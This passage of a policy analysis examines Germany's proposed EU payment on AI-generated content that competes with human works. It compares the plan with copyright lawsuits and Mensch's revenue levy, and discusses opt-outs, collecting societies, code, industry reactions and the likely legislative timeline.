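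Senftleben had already proposed a levy on AI output in 2023, and the German legal scholar Durantaye has recommended a levy on generative AI that collecting societies would pay out to rightholders. Robert Staats, a director of the writers' society VG Wort, outlined a similar right in November 2025 as his personal view, and GEMA told a Bundestag committee in February 2026 that payment should cover output as well. Cornelißen points out that collecting societies would benefit, since they deduct their administrative costs from what they collect, but finds no proof that the government took the idea from them.

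### What charging for output would solve

Hubig's main argument is that EU law can apply to content that a system generates in the EU, wherever the company trained the system. In GEMA v Suno, the Munich court applied American law to training in the United States, so a European rule that covers only training would miss many foreign models.

| | Lawsuit over training | Mensch's levy | Germany's plan |
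|---|---|---|---|
| What the claim or payment depends on | Copying a work for training | Selling AI models in the EU | Generating competing content in the EU |
| Which law applies | Normally that of the place of copying | EU law | EU law |
| What a rightholder must prove | That the provider used her work | Nothing, but she has no claim | Presumably that she owns works and has not opted out |
| What someone must measure | Damages | Revenue from AI models | Output that competes with human works |
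| Whether she can refuse training | Yes, by opting out | Presumably not | Yes, by opting out |

The territorial argument is a good reason not to rely on lawsuits alone. But it doesn't favor Germany's plan over Mensch's levy, which would also apply to foreign companies through their European sales.

The law would still have to define where a system generates content. When someone in Hamburg uses a chatbot that runs on computers in Virginia, the answer appears in Germany but is computed in the United States. If the location of the computers counted, companies could avoid the charge by serving European customers from abroad. Lawmakers would need to use the customer's location instead, as they would for a levy on sales.

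Germany's plan would also let rightholders claim payment without proving what a provider copied. Cornelißen explains that they can currently prove a model was trained on their work usually only if they recognise it in the output. The French presumption of use would make this easier to prove in court. Under the German plan, collecting societies would still need a way to divide the money. They could not trace each AI-generated song to the works behind it, so they would probably have to estimate each rightholder's share.

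### Is the payment for training or for competition?

A song in a familiar style that doesn't copy anyone's melody or lyrics does not normally infringe copyright. Charging Suno for such a song therefore requires a justification other than infringement, and the plan seems to combine two.

The payment could be a delayed fee for training, which a company owes once it starts earning money from the trained model. This would explain why only people who permit training get a share. But a company that has bought licences for all its training data should then be exempt, because it has already paid.

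Alternatively, the payment could compensate creators for competition from AI, which would explain why a company pays only for output that competes with human works. But a composer who opted out of training loses just as much work to Suno as one who did not, so excluding her would be unfair. Senftleben's levy was more consistent on this point, because it would support authors as a group.

The government may want to encourage rightholders to keep their works available for training. How well this would work depends on what they could earn by licensing their works themselves. Suppose AI companies pay €100 million a year and a million rightholders share it equally, so each receives €100. A photographer with 300 online pictures would be better off staying in, because no AI company will negotiate with her. A publisher that could sell access to its archive for €5 million would opt out.

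If half of the million opted out, the others would receive €200 each. AI companies would still pay €100 million, because the amount depends on their output, but they could train on fewer works for free and would need licences from the publishers that had left. They would probably ask for the payment to fall as more people opted out.

The plan would not fully solve the problem of copies on other sites either. If a newspaper opted out and a crawler still collected a copy of one of its articles from a forum, the newspaper would receive neither the collective payment nor a licence fee for that article.

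Some songwriters might not decide for themselves whether to refuse AI training. The LG München I's *Endurteil v. 31.07.2026* (2026), the judgment in GEMA v Suno, describes supplementary agreements in which rightholders transferred to GEMA the exclusive right to use their music in AI systems, for both training and output. A collecting society with such rights could make that decision for many members at once. It would have to weigh the licences it might sell against the members' share of the output payment.

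### What counts as competing with human works?

The German word "Werke" in the plan means creative works, not labour. An AI system that replaces a clerk competes with human labour, but the clerk may never have produced anything that copyright protects. Even if limited to creative works, the test would be hard to apply.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what her city council decided last night. The chatbot finds a report in the local newspaper and summarizes the result in three sentences, so she never opens the article. This answer clearly competes with the newspaper, even if it contains only facts, which Advocate General Szpunar says anyone may repeat.

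However, the newspaper would be excluded from the payment if it had opted out of training in order to sell licences for its archive, even though the chatbot looked up the article after training. The government seems to recognise that news needs separate treatment. It wants the Commission to examine whether copyright law has gaps when AI systems summarise current reporting, and whether publishers can enforce their existing right.

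The same chatbot could summarise the woman's own notes from the council meeting. That summary probably wouldn't compete with any published work, although the two answers might look almost identical. To tell them apart, the provider would have to record which material its system used for each answer, and this could raise privacy problems.

The Hamburg hotel's song is an easy case because the hotel might otherwise have hired a composer or licensed an existing tune. A grandson who generates a birthday song for his grandmother probably would never have hired anyone, but he might have played a recording. Nobody could find out what each user would have done otherwise.

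Lawmakers could presume that all output from a music generator competes with human music, just as states with private copying levies presume that private buyers use their devices for copying. This presumption would be simple to apply to Suno, which sells little besides generated music, but harder to apply to a general chatbot that occasionally writes a song.

EU copyright law protects computer programs as literary works, so there is a legal argument that AI-written code competes with human works. But Cornelißen considers it completely unclear whether the payment would cover code or, for example, a list of software tests.

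If the payment covered code, someone would have to decide who receives the money. GEMA and VG Wort represent songwriters and writers, not programmers. An employer usually holds the rights to code its staff write, and much of the code on the open web comes from volunteers who let others use it for free. If the payment did not cover code, coding tools such as Cursor would contribute little or nothing, however much they earned.

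The definition of output that competes with human works could matter more than the rate. Suppose a provider earns €100 million a year in the EU, of which €40 million comes from code, €30 million from companies' internal documents, and €30 million from articles, images and music for publication. At 1%, Mensch's levy would raise €1 million. A charge on only such output at the same rate would raise €300,000 if the definition excluded code and €700,000 if it included code.

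One subscription often covers all three uses, and the provider may not know how much of the price is for each. A commission could survey users, as the French private copying commission does, and apply an average split to each type of service. That would be less precise than examining every answer, but much cheaper and less intrusive.

Mistral might pay less under such a rule than under the levy Mensch proposed, because it mainly serves businesses and much of its output may never compete with published works. Black Forest Labs, the German image-generation company, might have to pay on nearly all its sales. Germany's plan could therefore take a larger share of revenue from a German company than from Mistral or a foreign provider that mostly sells coding tools.

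### How industry and creators see it

Germany's digital industry had already opposed major changes before Hubig presented the plan. Bitkom's *Update on AI & Copyright?* (2026), published in July by the industry's main association, argues that the mining exception and its opt-out already strike an appropriate balance. It warns that reopening the rules would cause years of legal uncertainty and hurt European AI developers, including start-ups.

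New legislation would create uncertainty, but the current rules are less settled than Bitkom suggests, because Like Company v Google is undecided and the Munich rulings are not yet final.

Bitkom also objects to applying EU copyright law to AI training in other countries, because copyright is territorial. The objection is reasonable against Germany's demand that foreign providers show they comply with EU copyright law. It does not apply to the output payment, at least if the payment covers only content generated for customers in the EU.

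Schwarzkopp doubts that the demand for proof can achieve much now that tools like Suno are so widespread. Corint Media notes that rightholders probably cannot directly enforce the AI Act's existing copyright duty in a private lawsuit. If the new duty worked the same way, a songwriter would have to wait for a regulator to act.

The German government warns that new rules could make AI models more expensive or less widely available. Cornelißen expects providers to pass the charge on to their customers. Companies that use AI for advertising or design would then pay more, while the effect on software teams would depend on whether the charge covered code.

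Creators' organisations have asked for more than Germany is offering. Initiative Urheberrecht's *Leitplanken für generative KI* (2026), a statement by a German alliance of authors and performers, calls for an opt-in, payment and effective enforcement. An opt-in would require AI providers to get permission before training. Germany's plan would still treat a rightholder's silence as permission, but it would pay those who stay silent, which the mining exception does not do.

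Collecting societies have welcomed the governments' push for legislation. Tobias Holzmüller, the head of GEMA, called the ministers' initiative a significant step, and GESAC, which represents European authors' societies, called it a strong signal. GESAC (2026) had said in May that Europe could not build its AI future on the unauthorised use of creators' works. Neither group endorsed the details of Germany's plan in these statements, but the statements show that both want a law and do not intend to rely on voluntary deals alone.

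### What could happen in 2027

Germany's plan would probably pass Parliament more easily than Mensch's levy. MEPs voted in March to let rightholders refuse the use of their works for training and to apply EU copyright rules to models from abroad, and the plan would do both. They may still dislike a standard payment that does not reflect the value of particular works.

Parliament has continued to work on the subject. The EPP Group, its largest political group, says in *Europe must put human creativity at the heart of its AI ambitions* (2026), a November statement on the culture committee's work, that artists must be able to keep making a living from their talent. Germany and Mensch could both claim to support this aim.

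The Commission's work programme schedules a package of draft laws that would affect copyright for the second quarter of 2027, according to Cornelißen. Such dates often slip, and it is unknown whether the package will include an output payment, a levy on revenue or only measures to encourage licensing.

Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text. The Commission proposed the previous copyright directive in September 2016, and the EU adopted it in April 2019. Member states had until June 2021 to put it into national law, almost five years after the proposal. At the same pace, a directive proposed in June 2027 would take full effect in early 2032.

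The EU could save up to two years by choosing a regulation, which applies without national legislation. But the 2029 European elections could interrupt the negotiations. Rightholders and AI companies will therefore probably have to rely on the existing rules, the courts and private licences for several more years.
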